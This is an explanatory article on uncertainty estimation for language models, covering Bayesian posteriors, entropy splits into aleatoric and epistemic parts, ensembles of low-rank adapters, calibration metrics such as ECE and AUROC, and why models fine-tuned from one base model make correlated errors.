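# Ensembles, Bayesian fine-tuning and dropout for language model uncertainty

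## Uncertainty about a language model's weights

Ensembles, Bayesian fine-tuning and dropout are ways of estimating how much a language model's answers depend on the particular weights its training produced. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Many settings of the weights would predict that text about equally well. Ordinary training returns one of them, called a point estimate, and a user who sees only that model's output cannot tell which answers would have been the same after a different training run. These methods therefore build several versions of the model, called members, and compare their predictions.

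Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, date the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to work from 1992 and 1995. For language models, most Bayesian work has been on fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of examples for some task.

### Two reasons why answers vary

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

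p(token k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 therefore has probability 0.36. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can instead read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, which makes the model an ordinary classifier. Most of the mathematics below is easiest to follow in that setting.

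Software that serves a language model usually samples each token from the model's distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers on two runs even though the weights haven't changed. Some of this variation is harmless, because even a model with ideal weights would spread probability over apple, pear and many other answers when asked to name a fruit.

Uncertainty about the weights is different from the uncertainty in one model's answers. Suppose two fine-tuning runs use the same data and differ only in their random seed, and both models are asked whether two rarely prescribed drugs interact. The first gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.2. If we draw a hundred answers from the first model, about ninety will be "yes", but they don't show that an equally good model would mostly answer "no". Drawing several answers from one model with fixed weights is called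 output sampling, and running the question through several settings of the weights is called weight sampling.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that methods confined to the output cannot probe uncertainty in the parameters at all. That is correct in the sense that output sampling leaves the weights fixed, but repeated answers can still reflect missing knowledge. Liu and colleagues class the variation between sampling runs as mixed, because a model may spread its probability over many answers about a drug when it had little training data on that drug. Weight sampling and output sampling can flag the same questions, and only experiments can settle how often weight sampling flags an error that output sampling misses.

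### From prior to posterior predictive

Write θ for the full set of weights and D for the training data. The prior, p(θ), states how plausible each setting is before anyone looks at the data. A common choice, and the one that Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, make, is a bell curve centred on zero for every weight, so that very large weights count as implausible. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a given setting assigns to the data. For a language model this is the product, over all the training tokens, of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability distribution over weights after seeing the data:

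p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

Ordinary training already works with the numerator of this formula. It searches for the θ that maximizes the sum of the log probabilities of the target tokens, which is the log-likelihood. Adding the log of a Gaussian prior centered at zero penalizes the squared size of the weights, which is known as weight decay, and the search then ends at a peak of the posterior. Ordinary training discards the rest of the posterior, including how broad that peak is and whether there are others.

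To keep that information, a Bayesian prediction averages over all settings, with each one weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive, or Bayesian model average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here x is the question and y a possible answer. Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, so in practice one draws N settings θ₁ … θ_N from the posterior, or from some approximation to it, and averages their probabilities:

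p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ p(y | x, θₙ)

In a toy example, the weights have only two possible settings, θ₁ and θ₂, each with a prior probability of 0.5. The data D are three tokens. Their probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 under θ₁, so its likelihood is 0.36, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 under θ₂, so its likelihood is 0.24. Then p(D) = 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.30, and the posterior is 0.6 for θ₁ and 0.4 for θ₂. On the drug question, "yes" has probability 0.9 under θ₁ and 0.2 under θ₂, so its posterior predictive probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Ordinary training would have picked θ₁ for its higher likelihood and given "yes" a probability of 0.9.

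The sampled average only estimates that 0.62. With ten random draws from the toy posterior, its standard error is about 0.11, and Samplawski and colleagues use ten samples throughout their benchmark. Real posteriors may be less split than this one.

In the toy case p(D) has only two terms, but for a real network it is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, identify as the key difficulty for large networks. The methods in this field differ mainly in how they get their N settings without computing this integral. Some only loosely approximate the posterior, and Sommer and Rügamer note that separately trained networks are a valid approximation only in special cases. The averaging formula is the same whether or not the approximation is valid.

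The posterior narrows as data accumulate, and with unlimited data the uncertainty about the weights would vanish. This is one reason to apply Bayesian methods to fine-tuning before applying them to pre-training, the initial training on an enormous body of text. Yang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, that fine-tuned models are typically overconfident while large pre-trained ones are reasonably well calibrated, and that fine-tuning takes little enough computation to leave room for more.

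### Splitting the entropy

Averaging the members gives a better-hedged prediction, but it hides how far they differed. To recover that, one uses entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible answers y

A certain outcome has entropy 0 and a fair coin has 1 bit. Let pₙ be the prediction of member n and p̄ the average over the N members. The total uncertainty is H(p̄). Because p̄ is an average, one can replace the first p̄ in its entropy by the members themselves:

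H(p̄) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ pₙ(y) log₂ p̄(y)

Adding and subtracting log₂ pₙ(y) inside the sum then splits the total in two:

H(p̄) = (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ) + (1/N) Σₙ Σ pₙ(y) log₂ ( pₙ(y) / p̄(y) )

The first term is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. Its inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of member n from the average, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the mutual information is zero exactly when all members make the same prediction. Because p̄(y) is at least pₙ(y)/N, the mutual information cannot exceed log₂ N bits, so values from ensembles of different sizes are not directly comparable.

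Some two-member cases, on a question with two possible answers, make the split concrete. All entropies are in bits.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 50/50 | 99/1 | 74.5/25.5 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

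The top two rows have the same averaged prediction, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. In the first, each member gives both answers a probability of 50%. In the second, the members are nearly certain of opposite answers, so almost all of the one bit of total uncertainty comes from disagreement. The third row is a mixed case, which *JUCAL* (2026) also illustrates, in which the members disagree about how much spread there is. In the last row, which matters most for what follows, both members put 99% on the same wrong answer, so mutual information is zero. Mutual information detects an error only when the members don't all make it.

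*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used this measure outside language models, to choose which examples to label next. The goal was to find the example whose label was expected to most reduce the entropy of the posterior over parameters. This expected reduction is very hard to compute directly, but it equals the mutual information between label and parameters, which can also be calculated as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. That calculation needs entropies only over a short list of possible answers, not over a parameter space with a huge number of dimensions. The best examples to label are those where the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions, as in the second row of the table.

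*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applied the usual terms to this split. The average member entropy is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove, and the mutual information is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. Gillis and Trappenberg call the division a modeling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the class of models one assumes. What "epistemic" should mean is also disputed, and here it means only disagreement among members.

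### Low-rank adapters

A bell-curve posterior over P weights needs a covariance matrix, a table with P rows and P columns that records how the weights vary together. For a model with 7 billion weights, the matrix has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which Yang and colleagues call "clearly intractable". Most researchers also lack the resources for the alternative of fully retraining a large model ten times.

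Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes the problem much smaller. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it as a cheap way to fine-tune. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which multiplies an input vector x. LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only an update to it, which it forces to be the product of two thin matrices:

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 in total, 256 times fewer. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the update BA is zero at first and the model is initially identical to the pre-trained one. Hu and colleagues reduced a fine-tuned checkpoint of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing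 a hundred adapted versions then takes about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

The low storage cost is what makes ensembles of adapters practical, and the small number of weights does the same for posteriors. Rank-8 adapters on Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, have roughly 6 million trainable weights. Samplawski and colleagues, working with models of up to 14 billion weights, report that a typical adapter run takes 5 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. The posterior predictive keeps its form, with the adapter weights Δ = (A, B) in place of θ:

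p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, Δ) p(Δ | D) dΔ

The full covariance of 6 million weights would still have 3.6 × 10¹³ entries, or about 144 terabytes at four bytes each, so every method simplifies further. One option is to ignore all correlations and store a mean and a variance per weight, 12 million numbers in total. Yang and colleagues instead keep correlations only within each layer and compress those.

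The adapter posterior is also limited in what it can express because the formula treats the pre-trained weights W₀ as fixed. Every member shares these weights, so they all inherit any errors from pre-training unless their adapters correct them. The posterior describes only uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning, which may be a small part of what determines its answer.

### How researchers score the estimates

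A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, if it makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes in one number how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin. For example, one bin might hold 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 45 are right, and another might hold 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Lower is better, but a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.7 and was right 70% of the time would have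 an ECE of zero, even though its confidence scores would not help find its errors.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p(right answer), usually with the natural logarithm, and lower is again better. Confident mistakes raise it sharply. A right answer given probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for one given probability 0.5. Only the true probabilities minimise NLL in expectation, so it depends on both accuracy and calibration, and a change in NLL may come from either.

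AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three right ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. Calculating AUROC requires first deciding which answers are right, which is easy for multiple choice. For free-form text, researchers rely on human graders, word overlap with a reference answer, or another language model as judge, and Liu and colleagues warn that this choice profoundly affects the conclusions.

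Temperature scaling takes little compute, and any method that takes more has to beat it. It divides all of a model's logits by one number T before the softmax, with T chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does too. In 2017, Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%, and found that fitting T took a fraction of a second. Their networks were much smaller than today's language models, but *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) still describes the method as arguably the most common approach to calibration. It adds that the fitted T is usually above 1 because classifiers tend to be overconfident.

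Temperature scaling is limited by having a single parameter, T. It also needs held-out data that resemble the questions the model will later face. On questions with two options it cannot change AUROC, because dividing every logit by the same T preserves the ranking of the confidences. With more options, the ranking can shift somewhat. If a Bayesian method described below improves only ECE, temperature scaling might have done the same, but an improvement in AUROC is harder to get that way.

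The other alternative is output sampling, which needs no second set of weights. Its simplest form measures how far repeated answers agree word for word, which overstates uncertainty when the same fact is phrased in different ways. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning, usually with a second model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, and computing the entropy over the groups. For example, if ten sampled answers give the year a bridge opened, and six mean 1931, three mean 1932 and one means 1935, the semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten meant 1931 but were worded differently, the semantic entropy would be 0, while the entropy over the ten distinct strings would be about 3.3 bits.

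## Ensembles of low-rank adapters

The most direct way to get N settings of a network's weights is to train it N times. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed this in 2017 as the deep ensemble. Several networks with the same architecture train separately from different random starting weights, and the ensemble averages their predictions. This average is computed in the same way as the sampled estimate of the posterior predictive, except that the weights come from ordinary training runs instead of a posterior.

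Copies of a large language model are expensive to keep. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, put one copy of LLaMA-13b, an open model with 13 billion weights, at 25 gigabytes. Fully fine-tuned copies also all start from the same pre-trained weights, which removes the random start that helps make deep ensembles diverse. Wang and colleagues therefore kept a single frozen base model W₀ and trained a separate adapter for each member. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, member n has the weights

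Wₙ = W₀ + BₙAₙ

Each adapter took up 30 megabytes and loaded in 0.1 seconds, compared with about 6 seconds for the whole model.

### What differs between members

All members share the base model, the architecture and usually the training set. They differ in the random starting values of A and in the order of the training examples. The random start matters even though B begins at zero and all members initially make identical predictions. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. The gradient for B is then GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero at the start. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η therefore moves only B, and the update to the weights is

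BA = −η G AᵀA

Every row of this update is a combination of the eight random rows of A. Two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by only about 0.2%, so two members with different A matrices move in almost unrelated directions in weight space. Their predictions can still change in similar ways, because both updates reduce the same loss on the same examples.

Wang and colleagues tested the two sources of randomness separately on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions. Ensembling helped with either source alone, and data order contributed more than initialization. They recommend varying both.

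A third option is to vary the training data between members. *POETS* (2026), which trains an ensemble of adapters on the last layer of a model, gives each member its own random weight for every training example, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Each member therefore skips about 37% of the examples and counts some others more than once. In the paper's experiments, this made the ensemble more diverse.

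The basic method has changed little since 2023. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses five rank-8 adapters with different random seeds and trains them for one pass through the data, compared with twenty in Wang and colleagues' work. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a version for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In this version, each adapter also has its own output layer.

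### Storage and computation

Researchers often adapt only the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In a 7-billion-weight model with 32 layers, that means adapting 64 matrices. If each matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, its rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights, so each ensemble member has about 4.19 million. Ten members add 41.9 million weights, or about 0.6% of the model. At two bytes per weight, they take up 84 megabytes on top of the model's 14 gigabytes, while ten full copies would take up 140 gigabytes.

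Adapting the key matrices as well raises the parameter count to 6.3 million per member. Mistral-7b has narrower value matrices, so it needs only 3.4 million with the original setup.

Ten members still need about ten times the computation of one, even though they share W₀. At the first adapted matrix, all members have the same input x, so the software could compute W₀x once and add each member's BₙAₙx. But the results differ between members, so the next layer's W₀ has to multiply N different vectors, and from then on each member needs its own pass through the rest of the network. The adapters themselves add almost no computation, since multiplying by A and then B takes 1/256 as many multiplications as multiplying by W₀.

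Generating text also takes memory beyond the adapters themselves. The software stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and these vectors differ between members. In the model above, they come to 32 × 2 × 4,096 numbers per token, or about 0.5 megabytes. A 2,000-token prompt takes about 1 gigabyte per member and more than 10 gigabytes for ten members, which is over a hundred times the size of the adapters.

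In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) measured memory use and running time for 16 versions of an image classifier with 87 million weights. The adapter ensemble needed 2.3 gigabytes of memory at inference, compared with about 22 for 16 full networks. It classified one image in 14.8 milliseconds, compared with 83 for 16 separate networks run one after another. A single network took 5.2 milliseconds, so the adapter ensemble took less than three times as long, probably because one image leaves most of a graphics processor idle. In training, with 32 images at a time, the adapter ensemble took 1,832 seconds per pass through the data and the separate networks took 1,824. Adapters therefore save memory, but they are likely to save little time when the processor is already busy.

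### Accuracy, calibration and regularization

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13b on six multiple-choice datasets with five adapters each. In most settings the average of the five was more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter. Adding members kept helping up to 20, the most they tried, but by less each time. The table gives their results for the five-member average, presumably without the stronger regularization described below.

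| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| ARC-easy | 2,249 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| ARC-challenge | 1,119 | 0.69 | 1.46 | 0.19 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 0.60 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| MMLU STEM | 411 | 0.41 | 4.04 | 0.40 |

The last three rows are the datasets with the fewest training questions, and on all three the ensemble did worse than uniform guessing. A model that gave each of the four options 25% would have an NLL of ln 4, or 1.39, and the ensemble's NLL was higher. On MMLU STEM its accuracy was 41%, and its ECE of 0.40 implies an average confidence of around 80%. All five members had overfitted to a few hundred questions, and averaging could not correct an error they shared.

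What did prevent the blow-up in NLL was regularization, meaning any change to training that keeps the model from fitting the training set too closely. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds: a penalty on the divergence between the fine-tuned and pre-trained predictions, stopping after one to three passes through the data, and a very strong weight decay on B. The last uses the update

B ← B − γ(g + λB)

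where γ is the step size, g is the normalized gradient and λ sets the strength of the decay. Their step size was 0.00005, so the strongest setting, λ = 1,000, shrinks B by 5% at every step, while the software's default of 0.01 shrinks it by 0.00005%. Because the model equals the pre-trained one when B is zero, the decay keeps pulling it back there. This usually cost some accuracy and improved calibration, and the combination of weight decay and ensembling consistently gave the best NLL.

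Strong regularization, such as a large divergence penalty or very early stopping, could also eliminate the gain from averaging, because members that stay close to the pre-trained model also stay close to each other. This problem was smallest with weight decay. Wang and colleagues did not compare their ensembles with temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in calibration it would have matched.

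Later results on small training sets were less favorable. In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) trained five adapters on Mistral-7b with smaller learning rates. Averaging clearly reduced overfitting on CommonsenseQA, but on the two MMLU subsets they found no significant difference between five adapters and one, which they attribute to the small training sets.

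They also found that when the ensemble trained on CommonsenseQA answered MMLU STEM questions wrongly, many of the errors had high entropy and low mutual information. The members made similarly uncertain predictions, so total entropy would flag these errors but disagreement would not. An ensemble trained on MMLU STEM had higher mutual information on new questions from that subset than on the other two datasets, which is hard to reconcile with treating disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar material.

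### When averaging helps calibration

Mühlematter and colleagues tested their method mainly on images, but included one language task, SST-2, in which a model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used BERT, a much smaller and older language model, with eight ensemble members and adapters of rank 64. The results are averages over five random seeds on 872 validation sentences.

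| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, all weights fine-tuned | 92.5% | 0.064 | 0.345 |
| One adapter | 91.6% | 0.059 | 0.292 |
| Eight models, all weights fine-tuned | 93.2% | 0.047 | 0.234 |
| Eight adapters | 92.7% | 0.038 | 0.208 |

An ensemble of eight adapters beat a single adapter on every measure. It was slightly less accurate than an ensemble of eight fully fine-tuned models, by about four sentences out of 872, but somewhat better calibrated. Much of the improvement in NLL over an ordinary fine-tuned model would be useful, but SST-2 is an easy task with two possible answers, so the results are weak evidence of how an ensemble would do on harder questions.

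Averaging hurt calibration in one of their image experiments. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, a single adapter had an ECE of 0.014 and an ensemble of 16 had 0.035, although accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.5%. This happens because an ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members. If one member gives two options 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the ensemble gives them 0.65 and 0.35, so its confidence is 0.65, while the members' average is 0.75. Averaging therefore improves calibration when the members are overconfident, as fine-tuned language models usually are, and worsens it when they are underconfident. Temperature scaling fixed the problem on CIFAR-100.

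A single adapter of rank 128, with about as many trainable weights as the whole ensemble, reached only 77.0% accuracy, so the ensemble's gain did not come merely from having more trainable weights.

### Is the average a posterior predictive?

Balabanov and Linander argue that an adapter ensemble approximates the Bayesian posterior. They take as their prior a bell curve centered on the pre-trained weights, which amounts to adding a penalty to the training loss:

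(λ/2) Σ ‖BA‖², summed over the adapted matrices

They then approximate the posterior by a set of very narrow peaks, one for each member, and look for the peak positions that make it closest to the true posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence reduces to a sum of the members' ordinary training losses, each with its own penalty, so training the adapters separately with those penalties minimizes it.

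The derivation is sound, but nothing in the sum makes the members spread out as the posterior does. Every term would be at its lowest if all the members found the same best setting. The divergence includes an entropy term that favors separate peaks, but that term is at most ln N, or 1.6 for five members, which is small compared with a loss summed over thousands of questions.

A model with a single weight θ illustrates the problem. Suppose θ has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and we have nine observations, each equal to θ plus noise of variance 1. The posterior variance is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. But the loss has only one minimum, so every training run ends at the same θ whatever its starting point, and the ensemble has a variance of 0.

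To repair this, each member can be trained on its own copy of the data, with fresh noise of variance 1 added to every observation, and penalized for its distance from its own random draw from the prior instead of from 0. Its best setting is then the sum of its nine noisy observations and its prior draw, divided by 10. Across members, this setting has variance (9 + 1)/100 = 0.1, which equals the posterior variance. The match is exact because the model is linear and the noise is Gaussian, and neither condition holds for a language model.

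A network's loss has many low points, so separately trained adapters end up in different places. How often they reach each place depends on the starting values, the data order and the step size, and there is no particular reason for these frequencies to match the posterior probabilities. In the earlier two-setting example, the posterior gave θ₁ a weight of 0.6 and θ₂ a weight of 0.4, for a "yes" probability of 0.62. The ensemble would give 0.55 if training reached the two settings equally often, and 0.9 if it always reached θ₁.

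An ensemble of adapters that differ only in their random starts and data order is therefore a useful heuristic, and its uncertainty estimates need checking against errors on held-out questions. The case that an ensemble approximates a posterior is stronger when the training noise is chosen to reproduce the posterior's spread, as some methods covered later attempt. *Soft Specialists* (Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan, 2026) similarly argues that independently trained members are not coordinated as posterior samples, but that suitable coordination during training can make them approximate a posterior.

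### Training members to differ

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues coordinate the members by training all the adapters together. For each training example with right answer y, the loss is

ℓ_α = −(1/α) ln [ (1/N) Σₙ p(y | x, θₙ)^α ]

with α between 0 and 1. As α approaches 0, this becomes the average of the members' separate losses, so every member has to explain every example. At α = 1 it is the loss of the averaged prediction, which can be low even when only some members are right. The gradient for each member is scaled in proportion to p(y | x, θₙ)^α, so members train hardest on the examples they already handle well.

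Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the right answer. As α approaches 0, their weights become equal and the loss approaches 1.20. At α = 0.5, the first member gets three times the weight of the second and the loss is 0.92. At α = 1, it gets nine times the weight and the loss is 0.69. Over many examples, this unequal weighting makes the members specialize.

Disagreement between members can then reflect contradictions in the training data. If half the training examples support one answer to a question and half support another, different members can learn different answers, and the contradiction shows up as mutual information. Under the usual definitions it would be mostly aleatoric uncertainty, since more of the same data would not remove it. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues intend this, but a user who reads the disagreement as missing knowledge would be misled.

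Simpler changes to the training setup can also increase diversity. In *POETS*, raising the rank of the last-layer adapters from 16 to 256 consistently increased it. *ST-LoRA* (2026), a paper on image segmentation, takes all its ensemble members from a single training run. These members were less diverse than fully fine-tuned ones, but with a cosine learning-rate schedule their mutual information was higher.

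More disagreement among ensemble members helps only if they stay accurate. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) took two copies of a partly trained model, continued training one as normal, and trained the other with a bonus for making predictions unlike the first's. They measured the benefit of pooling as the gap between the members' average loss and the loss of their pooled prediction. At full strength, the bonus multiplied this gap by 2.3 to 2.7, but the members also got worse, which canceled 93% to 106% of the added benefit.

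In a trial with the bonus at half strength, the pooled loss fell from 1.5346 to 1.5337 bits per byte of text. Two models trained separately from the start reached 1.5118, so the bonus closed about 4% of the gap. The experiment updated all the weights of small models, which had 3 to 51 million weights, so it is only indirect evidence about adapters on a large model.

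## Why models fine-tuned from one base model agree too much

Averaging several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Here, an ensemble is diverse when its members' errors have low correlation, so knowing that one member got a question wrong is of little use in predicting whether the others did too.

Suppose every member's error has mean zero and variance s² across questions, and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the sum of M errors contains M terms of s² and M(M − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the averaged error:

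s² (r + (1 − r)/M)

Ten members with r = 0.3 reduce the variance to 0.37 s², the same as 2.7 independent members would. With r = 0.9, the variance is still 0.91 s², equivalent to 1.1 independent members. Adding more members hardly helps, because the variance cannot fall below rs².

High correlation also makes disagreement a poor guide to error. The expected variance between members on a question is (1 − r)s². At r = 0.9 that is 0.1 s², while the average of ten members has an error variance of 0.91 s², so using the first to estimate the second gives a figure about nine times too low. The formula applies directly to numerical outputs, such as the probability given to one option. It doesn't apply directly to NLL and AUROC, but shared errors make those worse too.

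### The pre-training basin

Fine-tuned copies of one model have correlated errors partly because they stay close together in weight space. A basin is a connected region of weight space where the training loss is low. To test whether two trained models θ₁ and θ₂ share a basin, researchers evaluate networks on the straight line between them, with weights λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂ for λ between 0 and 1. If accuracy doesn't dip along this line, the models are in the same basin.

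Networks trained separately from random starting weights fail this test. When Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, mixed the weights of five such image classifiers, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell 68 percentage points below the classifiers' average. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, found no significant dip in accuracy between classifiers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. They call the region these models share the pre-train basin.

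To measure how much this hurts accuracy, they pre-trained the same architecture five times. They then compared ensembles of five models fine-tuned from one checkpoint with ensembles that used a different checkpoint for each member. Their best method for building an ensemble from a single checkpoint, StarSSE, fine-tunes one model normally and then starts all the other members from it, with a training schedule tuned to move them further apart. The table gives accuracy on three sets of images.

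| Task | One checkpoint | One checkpoint, StarSSE | Five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.39% | 97.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.30% | 86.82% |
| SUN-397 | 62.23% | 64.20% | 64.65% |

StarSSE closed about four fifths of the gap on SUN-397, just over half on CIFAR-100 and none on CIFAR-10. On artificially corrupted images it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning from one checkpoint.

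Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tried raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles during a single run and saving a model at the end of each cycle. With small learning rates, the saved models were nearly identical. With large ones, the models left the basin, and they overfitted more the further their weights moved from the pre-trained ones. Their accuracy on test images fell with every cycle, although their accuracy on training images did not. Wang and colleagues had the opposite problem, because strong regularization made their adapters too alike.

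Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned whole image networks, not adapters on a language model, so their experiments don't show whether adapter members also stay in the basin. They probably do, even though they move in nearly unrelated directions.

### How much diversity fits in one basin

Lion and colleagues asked whether a single basin limits an ensemble as much as these results suggest. They trained one network partway, then continued from that point five times with different data orders, which kept all five models in one basin. On CIFAR-100, this ensemble was clearly worse than an ensemble of five separately trained networks.

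Lion and colleagues then tried distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's output probabilities. The five runs began from the same shared starting point, but each imitated a different network from another basin. The members stayed in one basin, and the ensemble's accuracy rose to within 0.6 points of the separately trained ensemble's. They conclude that a single basin contains enough diversity to match an ensemble spread over several.

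Their own figures support a weaker conclusion. The last column below is the ensemble's accuracy minus its members' average accuracy, a rough measure of how much the members' errors differ.

| Five networks on CIFAR-100 | Average member | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate basins | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 |
| Separate basins, with distillation | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 |
| One basin | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 |
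| One basin, with distillation | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 |

Distillation improved the individual members in the single basin, but averaging them helped no more than before. Even if someone who only wants accurate answers may not care where the improvement came from, it matters for uncertainty estimates, because they depend on members disagreeing when they are wrong.

Distillation also closed less of the gap for a vision transformer, the type of network closest to a language model, and Lion and colleagues did not test pre-trained ones. The method doesn't save any computation either, because the separate networks must be trained before others can imitate them. They present it as proof that strong ensembles exist within one basin, not as a practical way to find them.

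### Reward models that differ in pre-training

Hardly anyone pre-trains a language model several times just to build an ensemble. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pre-trained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes up to 3 billion weights. Each run used a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned every checkpoint five times into a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out human preferences. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

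The differences appeared when the reward models chose among many answers. A language model wrote 64 summaries of each Reddit post, and a reward model or an ensemble of five picked the highest-scoring one. A larger reward model then judged whether that summary beat an ordinary one. With a single 3-billion-weight reward model, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared a checkpoint and differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pre-training reached 90.0%. On a dialogue task with 32 answers per prompt, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6% in the same order, so most of the gain there came from varying only the fine-tuning.

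The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and might have shared their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different language model as judge. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single reward models. Ensembles whose members had different pre-training still did better than the other kind on summaries, but on dialogue the two kinds did not differ significantly.

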